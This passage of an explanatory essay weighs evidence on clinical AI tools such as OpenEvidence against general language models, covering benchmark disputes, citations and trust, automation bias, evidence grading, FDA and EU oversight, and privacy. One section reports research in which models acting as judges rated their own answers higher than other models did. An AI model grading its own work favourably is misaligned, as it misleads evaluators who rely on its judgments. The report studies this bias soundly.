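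The paper suggests that a model's size, training and ability to reason across subjects may matter more than medical specialisation for some tasks. Oermann's point about wrong references is another possible explanation. The study tested neither explanation, and the paper acknowledges that it could not establish why the clinical tools did worse, because the companies keep their designs secret.

The general models also had search tools switched on, so all the products in the study could consult sources. The study therefore can't show whether sources improve or harm an answer. It also didn't score the citations, and one of the journal's referees complained about this.

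### The objections

Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and apologise publicly. The company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its API to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the authors had disclosed their interests as the journal requires. The interest is still relevant because TechTarget reports that the researchers suggest hospitals develop their own models. It could have influenced the study's design, but it seems less likely to have influenced clinicians who did not know which system had produced each answer.

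The company's second complaint is that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a general model may have learned the answers in training. Both referees whose reports the journal published had also raised this. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), an early version of the paper, relied entirely on these two tests. The authors responded by adding the real queries, which no model could have memorised because they had never been public.

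Another problem with HealthBench is that AI models grade the answers. The early version used only GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to grade answers on an OpenAI test. After the referees objected, the researchers switched to a majority vote by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These are the three general models in the comparison, so each had one vote on its own answers, while the clinical tools had none. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, told Palmer that such graders "tend to reward family resemblance".

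There is good evidence that models favour their own answers when they act as judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias remained when the researchers removed the detailed grading criteria, and it shrank slightly when they revealed which model had written each answer.

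The way the team collected the answers may also have hurt the clinical tools. It reached the general models through APIs but had to type every question into the clinical tools' websites by hand. In a separate study, Wu and colleagues tested several clinical products both ways. They did worse by hand in every case, though the dates of the two tests differed. Some of the OpenEvidence answers in the *Nature Medicine* study were also five months older than the general models' answers (September 2025 versus February 2026), which is a long gap in this field.

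None of this invalidates the results from the 100 real queries. One referee wrote that the physicians' ratings should be the primary evidence and HealthBench supplementary, which seems right. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, also found these results the most compelling. Ghassemi added that general models write more fluently, which would help them with human raters. OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had not explained how they selected the queries. The researchers published the scoring guide and sample queries but not all the queries, so nobody else can repeat the test.

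### A second comparison, on OpenEvidence's questions

Palmer reports that three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June. The three models again had web search switched on, but this time the researchers used OpenEvidence through its API.

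The raters were 149 practising US physicians, each of whom received questions from their own specialty. They saw two unnamed answers side by side and judged which was better on five measures. The main result is a win difference:

win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons

A system that wins as often as it loses scores zero. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons between the two, less accurate in 15%, and equally accurate in the rest. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to about 10 points when the researchers counted only answers that physicians called "much better".

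About two thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers. The rest also saw the citations.

| Measure | OpenEvidence's win difference, text only | With citations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +25 | +36 |
| Clinical utility | +30 | +46 |
| Completeness | +31 | +52 |
| Source quality | +39 | +59 |
| Verifiability | +26 | +60 |

The study's main analysis is the text-only column, in which physicians rated source quality and verifiability without seeing the sources. They must have judged from the wording, such as whether an answer named a guideline, so it is not surprising that they barely agreed about verifiability (a weighted kappa of 0.09).

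OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy grew by 11 points when citations were visible, although the texts were the same. This could be chance, since different physicians rated the two versions and the margins of error overlap. The citations may also have revealed which system had written the answer, or a list of journal articles may make an answer look more accurate. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five measures, so few can have opened the articles, and the accuracy ratings reflect specialists' quick impressions.

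None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, and Feng fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran the analysis without knowing which system was which. But the company supplied the questions, helped design the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Two of the authors, Patel and Jena, also worked with company staff to write the JAMA study of OpenEvidence's use. The company emailed 12,000 physicians and 1.2% completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin (+23 on accuracy, compared with +34 among account holders).

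### Why the two studies disagree

Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of system that won. Clinicians choose a tool to suit the question. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. The questions sent to NYU's GPT and to OpenEvidence may therefore suit the system that received them. Question length is a more doubtful explanation for the different results. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer, but Feng and colleagues published a random sample of 20 of their questions, and none is much longer than 30 words.

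The choice of questions can't fully explain why the results differ, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence scored far below the general models on it. When Feng and colleagues showed physicians answers to 187 HealthBench questions, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence, with a win difference of +14 points on accuracy. The most likely other reasons are who graded the answers and how the researchers obtained OpenEvidence's answers.

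Biased AI graders probably explain only part of it. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. These models also generally put OpenEvidence first, but they ordered the remaining systems quite differently. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the physicians and −1 the reverse, Gemini averaged 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. Combining the three into a panel did not fix this (−0.07). HealthBench's fixed criteria may also have lowered OpenEvidence's score, since its answers are written for clinicians and some of the test's conversations are with patients.

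The human raters also differed. The NYU study used 12 clinicians, not known to be matched to the subjects they rated, who scored each answer on its own. A specialist who compares two answers side by side is more likely to notice a missing drug or an outdated recommendation, but may also be swayed by length. Every system in Feng and colleagues' study did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, because their answers were about as long.

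Sponsor bias is hard to rule out in these comparisons. OpenEvidence came first in its own survey but a distant second in a comparison published by its competitor Doximity (2026), where physicians chose Doximity's tool as the best in 61% of cases, OpenEvidence in 26% and ChatGPT in 10%. A hospital choosing a tool should give little weight to either result and run a blind test on its own clinicians' questions.

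### A test of harm

Wu and colleagues' study of harmful advice, which also tested OpenEvidence, is better evidence than either of the June comparisons because specialists rated the possible actions in each case beforehand, so the results don't depend on which answer a rater likes. According to Palmer, the four clinical tools came from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The four tools did not differ significantly from one another.

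The clinical tools also lost less accuracy than the general models when physicians changed irrelevant details of a case. A prompt that encouraged complete recommendations helped the general models and hurt the clinical tools, but the clinical tools still outperformed the four best general models. The researchers kept most of the cases private and found no sign that any system had memorised the public ones.

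The tools tested were partly self-selected, since companies could choose whether to provide API access, and UpToDate's tool is not among them. It is also unclear how much of the clinical tools' advantage comes from searching the literature, because they also differ from general models in their instructions, their checks and the number of steps they take before answering. Wu and colleagues found that general models also improved when several worked on a case together. To find out what the sources contribute, a developer would have to switch off the search in an otherwise unchanged clinical tool, and none of these studies did that.

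The best clinical tools are probably safer than a general model for advice on managing a patient, and retrieval is probably part of the reason. When a general model already answers a question well, retrieval may add almost nothing or even make the answer worse.

None of the three studies followed patients. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Daniel Nadler, the head of OpenEvidence, has called for studies that compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths between health systems that adopted different tools by chance. Such studies are feasible, but the hospitals would differ in many other ways, and the tools would change before the results were available.

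### Real papers that mislead

A rater with two minutes per comparison will rarely notice that an answer relies on a poor study. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave for 150 prompts, about 33 per answer. They could not confirm that any was fabricated, and most were recent papers from high-impact journals. They did not test whether the papers supported the answers.

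OpenEvidence can misinterpret sources that it cites accurately, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies. The review found that the tool performed best on structured questions that guidelines cover and that its accuracy varied more in complex cases. Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and found inaccuracies both in its answers and in its summaries of its sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog. A doctor who trusts a summary without opening the paper would miss the errors in the summary.

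An answer can also summarise a paper correctly and still mislead. This can happen in at least four ways:

- **The study was on different patients.** A trial may show that a drug is safe, but only in people with healthy kidneys. The claim "a trial found the drug safe" has full support, and it is no help to the doctor whose patient has kidney disease. The abstract may not mention whom the researchers excluded.
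- **The abstract is more favourable than the paper.** If a trial measured ten outcomes and found a benefit for one, its authors may give that one most of the abstract. A system such as VerifAI, which reads only abstracts, cannot find the other nine.
- **The advice is out of date.** A guideline from 2015 is still a real document after a newer one has replaced it, and it may match the wording of the question better.
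- **The answer leaves out studies that disagree.** The systems in the BioGen evaluation were very poor at finding contradicting papers even when the organisers explicitly asked for them.

Software that compares each claim with its source would approve the answer in all four cases. A doctor who opens the paper has a good chance of noticing the wrong patients and some chance of noticing the overstated abstract. To notice the other two problems, the doctor would need to know about papers that the answer does not cite.

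### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer stands behind the findings, because of either honest error or misconduct. In 2021, a paper in *Breast Cancer Research* reported that tamoxifen suppresses the spread to the brain of breast cancers that lack oestrogen receptors. Tamoxifen works by blocking those receptors, so doctors do not normally use it for such cancers, and an AI system might well cite the paper to someone looking for an unusual option. The journal retracted the paper on 12 May 2025. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes how librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, used it to test three AI literature tools. They first confirmed that both PubMed and the publisher's website clearly mark the retraction.

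Citing retracted papers is one of the easier problems to fix, because PubMed marks retractions. A system can look up the current PubMed record for every PMID in an answer and reject those with a retraction notice. VerifAI's published index stops at February 2024, so a copy that nobody has updated would presumably still present the tamoxifen abstract as an ordinary paper. An organisation with its own index therefore needs to download retraction notices regularly, even if it has little use for the newest research.

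Even if a system checks whether the papers it cites have been retracted, a retracted finding can still reach its answers in two ways. The model may have learned the finding in training, before the retraction, and can repeat it without citing the paper. A review article may also have relied on the retracted paper, which is as hard to notice as a review that relies on an invented one. Even a perfect check would not have helped during the four years before the journal retracted the paper.

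### Grading the evidence

Guideline writers have a standard method for judging how much confidence a body of evidence deserves, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Its users include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, a non-profit network that produces systematic reviews. Vera Health, which sells a clinical AI tool, lists GRADE's four levels as high, moderate, low and very low.

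Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, while evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what people do and what happens to them, starts with a low one. A panel of experts then considers five reasons to lower the rating.

| Reason | What the panel looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the study | Women who exercise may have been healthier to begin with |
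| Inconsistency | Studies that disagree | The Danish study found a higher risk of severe pre-eclampsia with a lot of exercise, the New Haven study a lower risk |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question | The trial excluded people with kidney disease |
| Imprecision | Too little data to settle the question | The result is compatible with both benefit and harm |
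| Publication bias | Signs that studies with unwelcome results never appeared | Small trials all report large benefits |

The panel rates each important outcome separately, so the evidence on one drug may be rated high for blood pressure and low for survival. It also works from a documented search that others can repeat. iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE* notes that this typically takes weeks or months. Pennic (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that formal reviews therefore cover only a small fraction of the questions that come up in daily practice.

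OpenEvidence launched an automated version, EvidenceGrade, in July 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* describes how it works. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance, and combines the scores into one letter for the answer:

- **A:** the best study designs achievable for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews or well-conducted cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations.
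- **B:** suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest size, or observational evidence for a question about treatment.
- **C:** weaker material, such as narrative reviews and expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations.
- **D:** case reports, laboratory data or reasoning from biological mechanisms.
- **U:** the system could not assign a grade.

EvidenceGrade's letter grades give readers useful information that a plain list of references does not. A doctor who sees a D knows at once that the answer rests on little evidence, however confident it sounds. But the letters do not correspond to GRADE's levels. The evidence on exercise and pre-eclampsia consists of observational studies that disagree, so a GRADE panel would rate it low at first and probably downgrade it to very low. Under EvidenceGrade's published definitions, the same studies could earn a C or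 even a B, which the company describes as moderate evidence.

A single letter grade also hides differences within an answer. An answer about a new drug may combine strong evidence that it works with weak evidence that it is safe in old age, and the doctor may be asking because of the patient's age. iatroX, which sells a competing product, says OpenEvidence's own account acknowledges this compromise and several others. The search may miss relevant studies, especially negative ones. The system may also treat several papers on the same group of patients as independent confirmation, or count a trial twice if the answer cites both the trial and a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) that includes it.

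The missed studies matter most, because the grade depends on what the search found. If the search returns three good trials that favour a drug and misses two equally good ones that do not, the answer will be one-sided but may still get an A. A high grade also can't rule out the kind of error Wilson and colleagues found, in which the tool wrongly summarises a sound paper.

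## Whether readers can check the sources, and whether they do

A doctor can catch a wrong summary of a sound paper by reading the paper, but only if the doctor has access to it, can find and understand the right passage, and has time to do so. A source is checkable in principle if someone could do all this, such as a librarian with journal subscriptions and enough time. That is enough for an audit, but it doesn't help a reader who has to decide on a dose in the next five minutes and can't access the paper.

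### What checking takes

Anyone can check the claim that more than 270 minutes of exercise a week is associated with severe pre-eclampsia, because the finding is in the Danish study's abstract, which is free on PubMed. But readers need the full paper to see how the researchers measured exercise. Large teaching hospitals usually subscribe to the main journals, but small practices often don't, and patients rarely have access. OpenEvidence has a licence to draw on the full text of JAMA, so its answer may rest on a table that a reader without a subscription cannot open.

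Readers also need the supporting passage, because a reference to a 12-page article leaves them to find the relevant sentence themselves. VerifAI therefore displays the closest matching sentence from the abstract. With a quoted sentence, readers can quickly check whether the system misreported a number, but they can rarely tell whether the finding applies to a particular patient.

Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides checking into three steps. The first is to confirm that the references exist and contain what the answer claims. The second is to judge whether the system interpreted them correctly, including their limitations and any conflicting findings. The third is to decide whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. Ashoo, a physician, considers the first step straightforward and the second cumbersome, and doubts that anyone has time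 for the third. The three minutes per answer in the earlier cost example would cover little more than the first step. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in a study of hallucinations, a well-trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary. This labeling was done for research and was more thorough than anything a doctor would attempt between patients.

Readers cannot spot some errors unless they know the field. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* gives the example of stents for stable angina (chest pain on exertion). Two large trials, COURAGE and later ISCHEMIA, turned medical opinion against routine stenting. But in the first years after COURAGE, a search would have returned more papers in favour of stents than against them, and only a reader who already knew about the trial would have noticed the problem.

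A clinician working outside their specialty can usually read a trial report, but may not know that a newer trial exists or that specialists distrust a particular measure. Patients often lack both the ability to read the report and this knowledge of the field, and *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* gives this as a reason why errors in medical answers are harder to detect than errors elsewhere. But a patient may be able to spend an evening researching their one question, and they know their own history, so they may notice that a trial excluded people with their kidney disease. For many patients, a plain-language page from a national health service is a better source than the trial itself, because they can both open and understand it.

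### Do citations raise trust?

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 members of the public through an online research panel. Each participant typed in ten of their own questions, received answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations received links that Google had returned for the text of the answer, while others received links retrieved for other people's questions.

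Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, and four more made no clear difference.

The data only weakly support the claim in the paper's abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random. After adjustment for differences between participants, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 points below valid ones. Random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points above no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants had inspected a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, slightly below the figure for no citations, but this difference was not significant either.

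Most participants could not have known whether their citations were random. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number that showed its link only when the participant moved the mouse over it. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. For the other 90%, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one, so the quality of the links can explain little of the 0.27-point gap. The two groups probably differed for other reasons, including chance. The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes all the differences look more certain than they are. The experiment is best read as a test of how bracketed numbers affect trust when readers don't check the links, and they seem to raise it a little.

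About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, and the abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to check, so doubt may have led people to check, as Ding and colleagues expected of sceptical readers. Moving a mouse over a citation number counted as checking, which does not show that participants read the source, and some may have done it by accident. Those who uncovered a random link did not trust the chatbot's next answers significantly less.

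No one seems to have published figures on how often clinicians open the papers that an AI tool cites. OpenEvidence presumably logs when a user follows a link. If the company published how often users do so, by specialty and type of question, hospitals would learn much more about checking than they can from simulated cases.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

The best trial of faulty advice from an LLM involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave each physician 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult GPT-4o's advice and ordinary medical resources. One group received the advice unaltered, while the other received advice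 into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing each participant's group.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

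These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors reduced correct diagnoses by about 37 points in the cases they affected. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The physicians also had more than 12 minutes per case, which is more time than many doctors get.

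Both groups in this trial had training and access to medical resources, so the trial shows only that these were not enough to prevent the harm. It can't show, as Ashoo writes it does, that they made no difference to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own. The researchers did not vary whether the advice came with sources.

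An earlier experiment on mammograms shows how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review's figures are the shares of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

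| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the evidence in front of them, yet even the very experienced ones were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. A doctor who reads the system's conclusion before opening a cited paper may likewise see what the system led them to expect. However, reading an image differs from reading a paper, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a real product.

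Junior clinicians are also poor at noticing invented content. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which they reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. This supports the premise that readers, at least early in their careers, cannot reliably find errors by reading the answer.

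In a randomised trial that Solan (2026) reports, misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the diagnostic accuracy of junior medical students, and correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. If so, a doctor is likely to check least when the answer combines several papers from an unfamiliar field.

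The clinicians who gain most from AI are often the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of this gain disappeared when the suggestions were biased. Restricting these tools to experts would avoid many of the errors but exclude most of the people the tools help.

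Human review can also make a correct answer worse. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a JAMA article arguing that physicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model, so their supervision may lower accuracy. This is most plausible when a doctor overrules the system on instinct. A source should help here, because a reader who doubts the answer can check the source instead of relying on instinct.

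### Are unread citations worse than none?

If citations raise trust and few people read them, they may increase readers' confidence without improving safety. A reader who would have doubted an uncited answer might act on the same answer when a journal's name appears next to it.

A simple calculation shows when this would do harm. Suppose that readers act on a share *a* of the answers they have no specific reason to reject, check a share *q* of all answers, and catch a share *c* of the errors in those they check:

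errors acted on = all errors × (1 − *q* × *c*) × *a*

Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers contain a harmful error. Without references, if readers act on 80% of the answers and check none, they act on 32 of the errors. With references, if they act on 90%, check one answer in ten, and catch 70% of the errors in those they check, they act on 33 or 34. They would have to check about 16% of the answers to act on fewer errors than they did without references.

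These numbers are illustrative, and the assumed rise in trust is probably too large. Ding and colleagues measured a rise of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and they note that higher trust does not necessarily make people rely on a system more. The calculation also omits the benefit to the more trusting readers of acting on up to 96 additional correct answers. Still, it shows that references can fail to protect readers even when all of them are genuine.

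When many people read the same text, such as a printed guideline, a few who check its sources can expose errors for everyone. If 10% of readers check and 70% of those notice a given error, each reader has a 7% chance of finding it, and the chance that at least one of 50 readers finds it is 97%. But an AI system often writes a new answer for each question, so only one reader can catch an error in it, and the chance stays at 7%. Occasional checks can still improve the system if readers report what they find, though this would mainly help later patients. If doctors checked the answers to only 1% of the 271 million questions in the JAMA study, they would make 2.7 million checks, far more than any research team could afford.

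Software can check every reference before anyone sees the answer. It needs a reference to work from, so references are useful even if no reader opens them. Programs already find wrong PMIDs very reliably, but they are worse at judging whether a paper supports a claim. Their accuracy doesn't drop over thousands of answers, but they can't determine whether the evidence applies to a patient whose history they haven't seen.

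References also help after something has gone wrong. If a patient receives a wrong dose, the hospital can look up the cited paper and check whether the system misread it, whether a journal has since retracted it, or whether it concerned different patients. The hospital can do this only if it has kept the answer, its references and the version of the system that produced it. A citation added after the system wrote the answer may not reveal where the error came from, but it still shows what the doctor could have checked. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards under which physicians are accountable for harm from their use of AI, and an unopened reference could be evidence that the error was avoidable.

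So a hospital shouldn't count references as a safeguard just because they are present. But removing them would be a mistake, because automated checks and investigations depend on them. It would be better to show the relevant passage next to the claim, mark failed checks prominently, and measure how often staff open the sources.

According to Jeannot's summary in *OpenEvidence*, the editorial by Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross that accompanied the JAMA study argues that a citation does not validate an answer, partly because it cannot guarantee that the source applies to the patient. This problem remains even when readers check the source. A doctor who confirms that the cited trial exists and reports the stated benefit has completed only the first of Ashoo's three steps.

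The editorial also asks whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort that builds clinical reasoning. Recent graduates use OpenEvidence at about 2.5 times the rate their share of the workforce would predict, according to Nonalgorithmic, but nobody yet knows how this affects their training. If the effort does matter, heavy use now could leave fewer doctors able to check such answers later.

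### The independent-review test in US law

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one that the agency had issued on 6 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

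1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records, studies or guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

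For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends much more than a list of references. The maker should describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how the maker developed and tested the method, and what is missing or unknown about the individual patient. The user should be able to access and understand the sources.

One of the agency's examples is a program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. To qualify, it has to show the doctor how its maker selected the studies, identify the full reports and briefly summarise the strength of each study. The selection method is especially useful to include because it lets the doctor notice a one-sided selection that individual citations would not reveal.

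In another example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and reports a summary of its performance. The program fails the test, and the FDA would still treat it as a device, because the doctor cannot see which information it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which factors drove the recommendation. Accurate but opaque software can still be allowed under the rules for medical devices, which fits London's argument that medicine should judge these systems by testing them.

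Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, since a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. According to the National Law Review, "time-critical" could cover many healthcare settings, so developers face a considerable risk that their software will count as a device. Emergency physicians, who ask OpenEvidence the largest share of out-of-field questions, are also among those with the least time to check the answers.

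The exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the agency does not enforce device requirements for some lower-risk products. Under the law, only professionals are thus presumed able to assess the basis of a recommendation.

Developers have long found the fourth condition difficult. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the 2022 guidance's disclosure requirements as virtually impossible to meet, partly because developers did not know how much proprietary information they had to reveal. The current guidance allows other approaches that achieve the same purpose, and recommends putting the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader.

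The test covers only what the software lets doctors do, so a maker can pass it even if almost nobody opens the sources. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum for how often users must review the evidence or how many planted errors they must catch. Tests with planted errors would be a sensible addition, given how the physicians in Pakistan responded to faulty advice.

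### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on high-risk systems, with no exemption for software whose reasoning a professional can review. High-risk systems include AI that is itself a medical device and needs certification by an outside body. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and must supply instructions that state each system's accuracy and limitations. The people who oversee a system must be able to disregard or override its output, and the Act specifically requires providers to enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

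Under the Act as adopted, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028, so developers need to confirm which date is in force. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was due to start on 2 August 2026. None of these duties expressly requires a reference for each claim, so a certified system could probably meet them without citing any sources in its answers.

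## The case for in-house models from privacy and confidentiality

When someone asks a hosted model a question, the provider receives any patient details or trade secrets the question contains, even if the answer has good references. This is the main reason some organisations want to run the model themselves.

### Privacy, confidentiality and security

Privacy is a patient's interest in controlling who knows about their health. Confidentiality is the duty of a professional or company to keep secret the information that others entrust to them. Security is protection against people who break in, steal data or tamper with it.

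An organisation can fail to protect privacy, confidentiality or security without failing at all three. A nurse who uses a valid password to look up a neighbour's test results invades the neighbour's privacy and breaches confidentiality without breaking into the system. An employee who reveals the target of an unannounced drug, meaning the protein it acts on, breaches confidentiality without invading any patient's privacy. Health privacy laws don't cover the second case, so a drug company has to protect its target through contracts and trade-secret law, which generally requires the owner to have taken reasonable steps to keep the secret.

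### What leaves the building

Suppose a doctor treating a woman with high blood pressure in the 34th week of pregnancy pastes her referral letter into a hosted model to ask about pre-eclampsia. The provider receives the question, the doctor's account details, the time, and the whole letter, including irrelevant parts such as a note about her partner. If the doctor asks a follow-up question, the software usually sends the earlier messages again. The model's answer will probably repeat some of the patient's details, so it is sensitive too.

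The provider may then store the data it receives. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. The logs contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks, and OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect others from harm.

Other companies may also handle the data. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in a different privacy suit that the plaintiff had accepted terms that allow prompts to go to third parties. Even if that argument is right, a doctor who accepts such terms has not obtained the patient's consent.

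A hosted system that searches the web for references may disclose part of the question to more companies than one that answers from training alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that its agreements not to store data may not cover what outside websites process during a web search.

A drug company can reveal a secret to an outside AI service through its questions alone. A scientist might ask which tissues produce a certain protein, whether people born without it are healthy, and what side effects to expect from blocking it. A student could ask any one of these, but all three coming from one company's account in the same week suggest that the company is considering a drug against that protein. Deleting the names of people and companies would not help, because the questions still have to identify the protein.

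However, such a secret is usually temporary. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, which may make the target public. An HIV diagnosis, by contrast, can remain sensitive for the rest of the patient's life.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument for in-house models has four premises:

1. Some questions contain protected health information or trade secrets.
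2. A company that receives such a question can keep it, lose it, or have to disclose it to a court.
3. A promise not to keep or disclose the question does not remove these possibilities.
4. An organisation should not expose its patients or secrets in this way if it can get good enough answers without doing so.
5. Therefore, it should run the model in-house.

Many questions, such as whether exercise protects against pre-eclampsia, reveal nothing about any patient. A hospital could send these to a hosted model and keep the rest in-house. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for search in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*. They write that commercial embedding services capture meaning better than ordinary general-purpose models, but that privacy risks limit them to data that does not identify patients.

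Separating sensitive questions from harmless ones is difficult. Suppose, for example, that staff ask 200 questions a day containing patient details. A filter that catches 95% of them still lets ten leave the organisation every day. No filter can reliably recognise a drug company's secrets, because the same protein name can be harmless in one question and reveal confidential research in another.

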